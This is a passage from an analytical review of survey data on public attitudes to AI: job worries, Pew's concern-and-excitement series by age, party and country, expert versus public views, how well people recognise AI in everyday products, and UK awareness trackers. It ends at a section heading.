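Some of these comparisons exaggerate the gap. Northeastern University and Gallup compared a forecast about the country with a feeling about one's own job, and someone can expect job losses without being worried. Pew's 2018 comparison is better because both questions asked for forecasts, although all adults answered one and only workers answered the other. The King's comparison is the best because the same workers rated both worries on the same scale, and there was still a gap of 31 points.

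People could give both answers without fooling themselves. If machines took over the work of 36% of workers, they would be doing "much of the work", so the 82% and the 36% could both be right. Similarly, AI could eliminate more jobs than it creates while most workers keep theirs. Older workers may also expect to retire before machines take over their jobs, and in Canada and the UK, worry about one's own job fell with age in 2019.

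But people also tend to be more optimistic about their own lives than about the country, as Northeastern University and Gallup pointed out. King's found a similar gap on a question unrelated to jobs. It asked a random half of its sample whether AI tools were making people's ability to think for themselves better or worse, and 60% said worse. It asked the other half about their own ability, and 27% said worse. Excluding the 18% of that half who said they didn't use AI tools raises the figure to only about 33%.

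The size of the gap varied between countries. In 2019 Americans were the most pessimistic about jobs in general, yet American workers were half as likely as British or Canadian workers to worry about their own. Northeastern University and Gallup could find no clear reason for the difference. Workers in the three countries were about equally likely to say that their employer had cut jobs because of new technology.

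American workers have since become more worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% worried technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Gallup's figure was 22% in August 2023, so the increase is recent. By comparison, 31% of workers worried about being laid off for any reason in August 2009, after the financial crisis.

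Far fewer people say that AI will definitely take their job. *AI at Work* (2026), which summarizes a survey by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and Ipsos, reports that 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 a year believed AI would replace their job altogether, compared with 5% of high earners. About two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse in general, but that answer combined job losses with greater pressure on workers, so it doesn't show how many expected job losses.

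Actual job losses appear even rarer. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed American adults, about 3% of whom said they had lost a job to AI. Another 6% had moved into a role that AI had created, and 9% had received an AI-related promotion between 2023 and 2026. Because the poll covered only people with jobs, it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still out of work.

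## Pew's yearly question on concern and excitement

Since 2021 Pew has also asked Americans a broader question, which covers any reason for worry and not only jobs. About once a year it asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. The possible answers are "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" and "equally concerned and excited". Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series:

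| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The answers show which feeling is stronger, but not how strong either one is. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and sees nothing exciting in it gives the same answer as someone who is terrified of it. The middle option groups people who are both very worried and very excited with people who don't care. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that many respondents take a middle answer when a pollster offers one.

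Pew worded the question differently in 2021. It first told respondents that AI programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". In 2022 it dropped both the definition and the words "computer programs". Concern barely changed between those two surveys, but excitement fell by three points, which the new wording may have caused. The usual comparison, from 37% concerned in 2021 to 52% in 2026, therefore uses answers to two different wordings. Starting from the 38% of December 2022 avoids this problem and reduces the rise only from 15 points to 14.

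### The rise between December 2022 and August 2023

Nearly all of the rise in concern happened in less than eight months. Pew used the same wording in December 2022 and summer 2023 and surveyed more than 11,000 people online each time, so neither a change of method nor chance can explain the 14-point rise. Most of the increase came from the middle option, which fell ten points, while "more excited than concerned" fell five.

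ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the change, but Pew's figures don't separate the effect of the product from the effect of expert warnings about AI, or of the news coverage of both. The December 2022 survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release, when few people had tried it, so it works fairly well as a "before" measurement. Pew didn't ask the question again until the end of July 2023. In between, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement in May that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

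Pew's results make it less likely that the 14-point rise in concern came from people using ChatGPT themselves. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of adults had used it in 2023, so nearly every user would have had to become mainly concerned to produce that rise. By February 2026, 44% used ChatGPT, yet concern was no higher in June 2026 than in 2023.

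Greater awareness of AI alone doesn't explain the rise in concern either. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points, to 33%. But concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned in both surveys, so if each group had stayed as concerned as it was in December, overall concern would have fallen by about a point. What people were hearing about AI had probably changed more than the number of people hearing about it.

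### Why the step from 50% to 52% shows no change

Since 2023, concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. The latest step is within the margin of error for a difference between two surveys. With 5,023 respondents in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026, that margin before weighting is:

margin for the difference = 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/5,023 + 0.52 × 0.48/3,488) ≈ 0.022

That is about 2.2 points, and weighting widens it slightly. Rounding also adds some uncertainty, because 50% and 52% could be rounded from 50.4% and 51.6%.

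The same calculation gives a smaller margin for excitement, about 1.3 points, because few people choose that answer. The drop from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2026 is slightly larger than that. Excitement may be slowly shrinking, but the figures are rounded, so the evidence is weak.

### Who changed their minds

The flat total since 2023 hides large changes among age groups. The figures that McClain and Park published in August 2026 show the share of each group who were more concerned than excited:

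| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Among adults under 30, concern has risen by 13 points since 2023. The share who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. McClain and Park point out that 2026 was the first year a majority of this group was mainly concerned.

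That majority is uncertain because the 2026 sample may have included only about 300 young adults, which would give a margin of error of nearly 8 points. This estimate assumes that they made up the same share of the sample as in 2022, when the sample was much larger. The true figure could then be a little under 50%, and the eight-point rise since 2025 could be chance, but the rise since 2023 is too large to be.

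People aged 50 to 64 have moved the other way, which McClain and Park don't discuss. Their concern fell in each of the last three surveys, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and they are now the least concerned age group. The share who were mainly excited only rose from 7% to 8%, so most of the change must have gone to the middle option.

The parties have also converged. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Concern among Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023. Concern among Republicans fell nine points after 2023, which implies that it was about 59% that year, about 13 points higher than among Democrats.

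The return of a Republican president in January 2025 may explain part of this. Gottfried and colleagues found that between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. People may worry less about a technology when their own party oversees it. But most of the rise in concern among Democrats came before 2024, when a Democrat was president, so it needs another explanation.

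### The same question in 25 countries

In 2025 Pew asked its question in 24 other countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* combines the American survey of June 2025 with interviews of 28,333 adults elsewhere between January and April. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in ten, and used a randomly recruited panel in Australia.

Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. A median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked, so India counts no more than Greece. This avoids the problem with the World Risk Poll, whose worldwide figure depends heavily on China, though Pew's survey didn't include China.

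Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at about half of adults. It was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%). The news site Axios ran the story under the headline *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), although Italians were just as concerned and Pew had surveyed only 25 countries. No more than about 30% of adults in any surveyed country were mainly excited, and in 15 countries the middle option was the most popular answer.

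Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* interprets Pew's data as showing that people in richer countries are more pessimistic about AI. The World Risk Poll had found no such pattern, but the results don't strictly conflict because Pew asked a different question and surveyed no low-income countries.

All 13 countries where Pew interviewed people by phone are high-income, while nine of the ten where it interviewed them in person are middle-income, Israel being the exception. Any effect of face-to-face interviews would therefore look like an effect of national income. Neither explanation fits Brazil, where people were among the most concerned despite lower incomes and in-person interviews, or South Korea, where people were the least concerned despite high incomes and phone interviews.

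Awareness was also higher in richer countries. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Low concern in a country where few people know much about AI may partly mean that many have no opinion yet.

Within countries, age made the most difference. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, report that 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. Older adults were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries. In many of them, older people were also less likely to answer the question. Counting only those who answered would widen the age gap, so missing answers can't explain it. The American gap was already comparatively small in 2025, and concern has since risen among young Americans, making the United States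 more unusual.

Women were more concerned than men in some countries. In the UK, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned. People who spent less time online also tended to be more concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 20% of people who were online almost constantly and 52% of everyone else were mainly concerned. Age probably explains much of that gap, since young Greeks are likely to spend more time online.

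Pew asked about AI again in 2026, this time in 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes concern as growing "in some places". A median of 37% were mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). That is three points more than in 2025, but at least 12 of the countries were new, which could have moved the median even if nobody changed their mind.

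### Experts and the public

AI experts answer Pew's question very differently from the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024 with 1,013 experts surveyed between August and October. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, looking up email addresses for those in the United States, and asking them to confirm that they worked on AI or a related topic.

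| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
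| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The expert figures describe only the people who replied. Pew left the answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession well enough to weight a sample. Enthusiasts or critics may have been more willing to take part, and there is no way to check.

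The experts were also divided by gender, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. The predominance of men in AI does not explain the gap between experts and the public, or at least not most of it. Women experts were still more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts who worked in business.

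Experts understand AI but still shared some of the public's worries about it. They were just as worried about inaccurate information, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Most people in both groups feared that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. Experts were much calmer about some issues, such as jobs. That may be because they know more about AI, but it may also be because they build or study it for a living and can expect to gain from its growth in a way that most workers can't.

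Experts were sometimes more pessimistic than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers over 20 years, compared with 33% of the public.

### Chatbots and expected effects in February 2026

In February 2026 Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about how they used AI and what they expected from it. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, including 24% who used them daily. The share in 2024 was 33%, but that year Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. Searching for information was the most common purpose (42% of adults), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Another 10% of adults used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

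Thirty percent of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said that they hurt it. Half of adults don't use chatbots, so among users the shares are about 61% and 10%. Opinion was closer on creativity, with 21% of adults saying that chatbots helped it and 11% saying that they hurt it.

Expectations for the next 20 years were much less positive:

| Effect of AI over 20 years | Negative | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Not sure |
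|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| On the respondent personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

As with jobs, people were more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. In 2026, 31% expected AI to have a negative effect on them, compared with 43% who expected it to harm them in August 2024. The difference probably reflects a change in the answer options rather than a fall in worry. Pew divided the 2024 results only into benefit, harm and unsure, but in 2026 it added "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose. The share expecting a good effect hardly changed, going from 24% to 23%.

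Most respondents (63%) also thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% were happy with the pace and 2% wanted it to go faster. Seventy-one percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure.

Young adults were again the most pessimistic. Among those under 30, 48% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those aged 50 and over. They were also more likely to expect a negative effect on themselves (37%, compared with 30% and 28% in the two older groups). This survey asked a different question four months before the June survey, in which 55% of adults under 30 were mainly concerned, so the rise in concern among young adults probably isn't a fluke of one small sample. Avoiding the technology doesn't explain the rise either, since 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, twice the share among older people.

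## Do people recognise the AI they already use?

Pew's yearly question is about AI "in daily life", so the answers depend on what people think AI does there. Most people don't notice the AI in some products, or in many of the decisions that organisations make about people, but the best-known figure for how many people overlook AI is exaggerated.

### Pew's six questions

Pew's December 2022 test had six multiple-choice questions, each about a different part of everyday life. Each question had four options, one of which Kennedy and colleagues counted as AI, plus "not sure". The last column of the table excludes people who chose "not sure" or gave no answer.

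| Topic | Option that Pew counted as AI | Chose it | Most popular wrong option | Not sure | Correct among those who picked an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health products | Fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep | 68% | Pulse oximeter (4%) | 22% | 87% |
| Customer service | Chatbot that answers questions immediately | 65% | Online feedback survey (8%) | 20% | 82% |
| Online shopping | Recommendations based on past purchases | 64% | Stored account information (7%) | 20% | 81% |
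| Devices in the home | Security camera that sends an alert about an unrecognised person | 62% | Thermostat programmed to change the temperature at certain times (8%) | 21% | 79% |
| Music | Playlist recommendation | 57% | Bluetooth connection to speakers (9%) | 21% | 72% |
| Email | Sorting messages into spam | 51% | Scheduling an email (13%) | 27% | 70% |

On average people got 3.7 of the six right. The 30% who got all of them sounds low beside the results for single questions, but one miss was enough to drop out of that group, and only 51% got the email question right. If knowing one answer had made people no more likely to know another, the share with all six right would have been far lower:

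0.68 × 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.62 × 0.57 × 0.51 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The real share was about six times that. People who recognised AI in one product tended to recognise it in the others, which suggests that the test measured a general idea of what AI is more than knowledge of particular products. Some people answering "not sure" throughout would produce a similar pattern.

Kennedy and colleagues analysed the difficulty of the six questions and found them all relatively easy, so a perfect score doesn't indicate expertise. The test is best at separating people with slightly below-average knowledge from those who know less, and it does little to measure differences among the well informed.

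Education and income made the most difference:

| Group | All six correct | Two or fewer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 53% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree | 46% | 15% |
| Some college | 28% | 27% |
| High school or less | 14% | 51% |
| Upper income | 52% | 15% |
| Middle income | 33% | 26% |
| Lower income | 15% | 48% |
| Ages 18–29 | 35% | 28% |
| Ages 30–49 | 38% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 29% | 31% |
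| Ages 65 and over | 18% | 44% |

Part of the education gap may come from practice at multiple-choice questions. The age gap was smaller, and adults under 30 did no better than those aged 30 to 49. But age made a large difference on some questions, such as the one where 65% of adults under 30 picked the playlist recommendation, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may be less likely to stream music, in which case the question tested familiarity with the product as well as with AI. Only 6% of people who went online about once a day or less got everything right.

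Men were more likely than women to answer all six questions correctly (38% against 23%), but on each question women were more likely to say "not sure". Researchers have found the same in tests of scientific and political knowledge. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to a difference in willingness to guess. Republicans and Democrats scored about the same.

### What a wrong answer shows

Pew told respondents to select "not sure" if they didn't know, and on every question except the one about music, more people did that than chose a wrong option. On the email question, 49% of respondents didn't give the correct answer; 27% selected "not sure" and 22% chose a wrong option. Some people who selected "not sure" may have had a correct hunch but not trusted it, so the results probably understate what some people know.

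Guessing, by contrast, raises the scores. If all the wrong answers were blind guesses among four options, there should be one lucky right answer for every three wrong ones. On that assumption, about 7 of the 51 percentage points on the email question came from luck, and 44% of people knew the answer. The correction for fitness trackers is only about 3 points, but respondents could find that answer by elimination without knowing that trackers use AI, because the alternatives included a thermometer that goes under the tongue and a home Covid test.

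Whether an answer is wrong also depends on what counts as AI. Earlier in the survey, respondents had read Pew's definition, which describes AI as learning to do human tasks such as recognising pictures. A camera that spots a stranger fits that definition well, but analysing somebody's sleep doesn't, because people hardly ever did it by hand. Scheduling an email requires no learning, but a secretary might once have done it, which may be why it was the most popular wrong answer in the test. The thermostat in the question only follows a timer, but some thermostats learn a household's habits, and an owner of one could easily have had it in mind.

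The answers Pew counted as correct have exceptions too. Many customer service chatbots in 2022 followed a script, and a basic spam filter can work from a list of blocked senders. Pew's answer was still the best of the four options on each question. But someone who understood how a shop picks its recommendations, and called the method statistics rather than AI, would have been marked wrong.

The question's format matters as much as the definition of AI. When Zhang and Dafoe showed Americans a list of ten technologies in 2018, only 28% ticked recommendations on Netflix or Amazon as AI. Four years later, Pew asked people to choose the likeliest of four options, which is much easier than deciding on each item in a list, and 64% picked shopping recommendations. The two results therefore can't show how much people had learned.

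Pew also asked people for their impression of how often they interacted with AI. Twenty-seven percent said at least several times a day and 44% said less than several times a week. Even among those who got all six questions right, 25% said less than several times a week. Most of them presumably had an email account with a spam filter. They recognised that spam filters use AI when Pew listed this as an option, but apparently didn't think of it, or didn't count it, when estimating their own use.

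### Gallup's comparison of use and belief

Gallup's best-known figure on the subject depends on that kind of recall. Gallup ran the survey with Telescope, an organisation that backs products and policies for managing the effects of technology. Respondents said whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week and, separately, which products they had used (Jones, 2025, *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*). Gallup (2025) reported that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product, while 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counted as AI-enabled. Gallup concluded that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without being aware of it.

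Gallup used a good sample of 3,975 adults, all from a panel it recruits at random. It questioned them online between 26 November and 4 December 2024 and gave a margin of error of 2.6 points. The weak point is the list, which included only navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025).

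Hardly anybody goes a week without using any of the six. In YouGov's *Technology Usage* (2026), a May 2026 survey of 2,211 American citizens, only 3% said they never shopped online, 5% never used social media, 6% never used weather apps, 6% never used maps or navigation apps and 9% never streamed films or television. A list like Gallup's will therefore produce a figure close to 100% whatever people know about AI. The figure was 85% in an earlier Gallup survey, whose list included navigation, streaming and ride-sharing apps, according to MIT Technology Review's *Most Americans are already using AI*. Some of the rise to 99% may reflect growing use of apps, but the later list added weather apps, shopping websites and social media, which nearly everyone uses.

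Some items on the list are also doubtful examples of AI. According to Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they’re using AI* (2025), the survey defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Weather forecasts have traditionally come from physical simulations of the atmosphere, and looking up tomorrow's temperature is a strange example of using AI. Streaming services use AI to recommend films, but a viewer may ignore the recommendations and search for a title. Ellyn Maese, a researcher at Gallup, told Axios that people were confused about "what is just a computer program versus what is truly AI", but the survey's list doesn't clearly separate the two either.

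The 36% is also an imperfect measure of recognition, because it is the share who said they had used AI in one particular week rather than the share who know that these products contain it. Jones reports that most respondents recognised virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa as AI, but fewer recognised weather, map and streaming apps. Someone who knows that Alexa is AI but doesn't own one could correctly say they hadn't used it.

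Others who quote the survey have tended to drop this distinction. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* states that only 36% "realize that these products use AI". Tech Brew mistakenly reported that 64% had said they used products with AI, when 64% was the share who hadn't said so.

A Pew result from the same year shows how much the wording matters. Brookings reports that 57% of Americans told Pew they interacted with AI at least several times a week, 21 points more than the share who told Gallup they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, even though Pew's threshold was higher. Both organisations recruit their panels at random, and the difference is far too large to be sampling error. "Interact with" may cover more than "use", since people can interact with a customer service bot or a recommendation without feeling that they have used a product.

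I would therefore treat Gallup's "almost two-thirds" as an upper estimate. Many Americans don't think of maps and streaming as AI, which fits Pew's finding that over 40% didn't pick playlist recommendations. But a list of only products whose main function depends on AI would probably have produced a much smaller gap.

### AI that people use and AI used on them

Pew and Gallup mostly asked about products that people choose to use. Someone using such a product might work out that it uses AI. But a bank, a police force or a welfare office can also use AI on people who never see the software and may receive only a decision.

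The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a UK survey that covered both kinds. The Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They surveyed 3,513 adults in October and November 2024, using a randomly recruited panel run by the research organisation NatCen. Of the panel members invited, 62% took part. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the results to match the population.

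Respondents read a definition of AI, then said whether they had heard of each of eight uses. The last column of the table is a rough classification of who decides to use each one.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Who decides to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | The owner or passenger |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | The police |
| General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT | 61% | The user |
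| Mental health chatbots | 25% | The user |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | A hospital or care home |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24% | The lender |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | The government |

At least half of adults hadn't heard of the eighth use, assessing cancer risk from a scan.

News coverage explains which uses of AI people have heard of better than whether they use the system themselves or have it used on them. Nearly everyone had heard of police facial recognition, which is used on people, but only a quarter had heard of mental health chatbots, which people use themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the media often discuss driverless cars and facial recognition, but cover the systems for loans and benefits less. Driverless cars were the most familiar use, even though few Britons had ever been in one. Benefits systems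 were the least familiar, with lending close behind.

"Heard of" is also a weak measure because the survey didn't test whether people could tell when an organisation was using AI. The Institute asked about personal experience only for language models, which 40% had used, and mental health chatbots, which 7% had used. It left out the other six because people would probably find it hard to say whether they had experienced them. A borrower, for example, can't report how often a lender has used AI to assess them if the lender never tells them. That information would have to come from the organisations that use the systems.

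The Institute says awareness of the systems for assessing risk and eligibility hasn't grown significantly since its first survey in late 2022, although these are "likely to be impacting large numbers of people". The paper it cites on their spread is about generative AI in the public sector, which writes text or makes images, so it isn't good evidence about welfare assessment. The comparison over time is also limited. The 2022 survey left out Northern Ireland and, as Modhvadia (2025) explains in *How do people feel about AI?*, asked different respondents about different uses from a list of 17. The 2024 survey dropped unlocking a phone by face, smart speakers and targeted adverts to make room for larger samples of each group, which removed most of the everyday products that would have allowed a comparison with Pew.

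In 2024, 59% of adults were concerned about using AI to assess eligibility for benefits, but only 18% had heard of this use. So at least 41% of adults were concerned about a use they hadn't heard of before the survey.

People may also see AI where there is none. In the same survey, 67% said they had experienced harms from AI at least a few times. The most common were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. But scam victims rarely find out whether a person or a program wrote the message. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, a German study, mentions a 2019 survey from Hamburg in which only 39% of respondents could tell an AI-written text from a human-written one. AI writes far better now, so the 67% could be much too high or much too low.

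The same study describes German surveys about algorithms, a broader category than AI. In 2018, 45% of Germans couldn't say what an algorithm was, and most didn't know that organisations used them in various fields. By 2022, more Germans knew about these uses. The flat awareness seen in Britain may therefore not hold everywhere.

Americans seem to distinguish between using AI and having it used on them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them. In the UK, 65% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, though such a procedure helps only those who know that AI was involved.

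### Low self-ratings and reasonable descriptions in Australia

An Australian study gives a more favourable picture of public understanding. In *Australian public understandings of artificial intelligence*, Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba (2022) used a nationally representative 2020 survey of 2,019 adults to compare how much people thought they knew about AI with how they described it. Most rated their own knowledge as low, yet many gave reasonable descriptions. According to the Australian Computer Society's news report *What Australians really think of AI*, 90% were aware of AI but only about a quarter said they knew much about it.

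Later researchers have overstated this finding. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, summarise it as showing that most participants had "a sufficient working understanding" of AI. Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba wrote more cautiously of a "considerable range" of basic understandings that were "relatively 'plausible'". ACS adds that the most popular descriptions involved robots taking on work or taking over the world, which makes "sufficient" seem too strong.

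Describing AI as "machines that do human work" is a fair answer to the question of what AI is, since it is close to the definitions that Pew and Gallup gave their own respondents. But it is little help in deciding whether a music app uses AI, so Australians could have a decent general idea of AI and still do badly on Pew's questions.

Pew's results support the Australian finding that people who rate their knowledge modestly may know a fair amount. Americans who had heard only "a little" about AI got an average of 3.8 questions right, compared with 4.7 for those who had heard "a lot". Those who had heard "nothing at all" averaged 1.4, about the same as the 1.5 expected from blind guessing among the four options. People who say they know little about AI are therefore very different from people who have never heard of it, though headlines about public ignorance can cover both groups.

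### Whether chatbots have made AI easier to notice

Pew ran its test before chatbots became popular, and nobody appears to have repeated its six questions since or run a comparable test in 2025 or 2026. The UK's statistics office has asked adults whether they can recognise when they are using AI, but that measures their confidence rather than their ability. The best recent evidence is what people say about their own contact with AI.

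Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues report in *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) that 36% of US adults in February 2026 said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in December 2022. The share who said they did so less than several times a week fell from 44% to 34%. Only 24% of adults in the February survey used chatbots daily, so at least 12% must have been counting something else, such as recommendations or virtual assistants.

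The share of adults reporting contact with AI at least several times a week rose by only about 11 points in those years, to 66%, even though chatbots went from almost no users to about half of adults. Many chatbot users had probably been noticing AI that often already, or use chatbots too rarely to change their answer.

A third of Americans still report little contact with AI, and some of them must be overlooking it. In YouGov's survey, 85% of American citizens said they used email often. Even if the other 15% were all among the 34% who reported little contact with AI, at least 19% of adults would be regular email users who didn't count their spam filter. This figure is rough because it combines two surveys and "often" is vague.

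Pew also asked, for the first time, what technology came to mind when people thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, 7% named images and videos, and only 3% named search engines. In the UK in 2018, a quarter of people mentioned robots when describing AI. The question and the country were different, but people's picture of AI seems to have moved from robots towards something they can use.

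That shift could make other kinds of AI harder to notice. Tech Brew suggests that people have come to use "AI" to mean generative AI, which would leave out navigation, fraud detection and most of Gallup's list. A person who thinks of ChatGPT when asked about AI may be less likely to think of a map app than someone with no clear picture of AI. Nobody has tested this directly. Repeating Pew's six questions would be an easy test, since a fall in the share of people who recognise AI in spam filters or playlists would be hard to explain otherwise.

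Even AI use that people are aware of is difficult to measure. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos. Pew had found 24% using chatbots daily in February, three times Epoch's figure for the following month. The growth within Epoch's series is more trustworthy than either pollster's estimate of how many people use AI.

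*You can stop using AI* (Vargas, 2026) describes a UK survey in which some people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, while most thought exposure had become difficult or impossible to avoid. Most evidently believe that AI is all around them, though that doesn't mean they can recognise it.

Companies are building chatbot technology into older products, where it is less obvious. In a July 2025 poll, searching for information was the most common use of AI that Americans reported. Cheddar's *40% of US adults have used AI for work tasks* notes that even this may be an undercount, because Google had been placing AI-generated answers above its search results for more than a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute says its figure of 40% for language model use may also be too low, since some of the other 60% may have used one through a search engine without realising it.

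## UK government surveys of what people know about AI

Since 2021, UK government surveys have mostly asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI. Few surveys test that knowledge, as Pew's did. Nearly all UK adults now say they have heard of AI, but the share who say they can explain it varies by up to 14 percentage points between surveys taken within a year of each other.

### The tracker's four waves

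CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) reported the first wave of a survey that ministers have since cited as a guide to policy. The polling firm Savanta ran it in December 2021 and again in the summers of 2022, 2023 and 2024. By the last wave, CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Each time, Savanta questioned between 4,200 and 5,000 adults online. It recruited them from opt-in panels through the company Cint and set quotas for age, sex, ethnicity, region and social grade.

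Savanta asked, "Have you ever heard of the term Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" The four main answers were that respondents had never heard of it, had heard of it but couldn't explain it, could explain it partially, or could explain it in detail.

| Wave | Had heard of AI | Could explain it at least partially | Could explain it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 90% | 63% | 13% |
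| June–July 2022 | 89% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2023 | 95% | 66% | 12% |
| July–August 2024 | 96% | 71% | about 16% |

The last figure is an estimate from the results by age. In 2024 the share who could explain AI in detail was 29% among people aged 18 to 34, 15% among those aged 35 to 54 and 7% among those aged 55 and over. Weighting these by the size of each group gives:

(29 × 1,364 + 15 × 1,622 + 7 × 1,961) / 4,947 ≈ 16

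The most likely explanation for the fall between the first two waves is that the samples differed in ways that the weighting didn't correct. People don't forget what AI is in seven months, and chance is a poor explanation because the margin of error for the difference would be only about 2 points if the samples were random. CDEI used the same question and weighting both times, but it cut some earlier questions about people's digital habits, which might have affected how confident they felt when they reached the question about AI.

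Whatever the cause, the tracker can move by 7 points when the public has probably not changed. That makes it hard to tell how much ChatGPT, released between the second and third waves, affected people's confidence. The share who could explain AI at least partially rose by 10 points from 2022 to 2023, but by only 3 points from 2021 to 2023. CDEI's 2024 report starts the trend at the second wave, so it shows the steeper rise. The increase in awareness is more convincing, because awareness was about 90% in both waves before ChatGPT and about 95% in both waves after.

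In the 2022 report, 46% of people chose the partial answer and 10% chose the detailed one, so 56% could offer "at least a partial explanation". CDEI uses that figure elsewhere, but one sentence in the report gives 46%, which leaves out the people who chose the detailed answer.

In 2024, 79% of people aged 18 to 34 said they could explain AI at least partially, compared with 63% of those aged 55 and over. The gap between graduates and non-graduates was similar (79% against 65%). A quarter of Londoners said they could explain AI in detail, a higher share than in any other part of the UK.

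### "Scary", and what people expected

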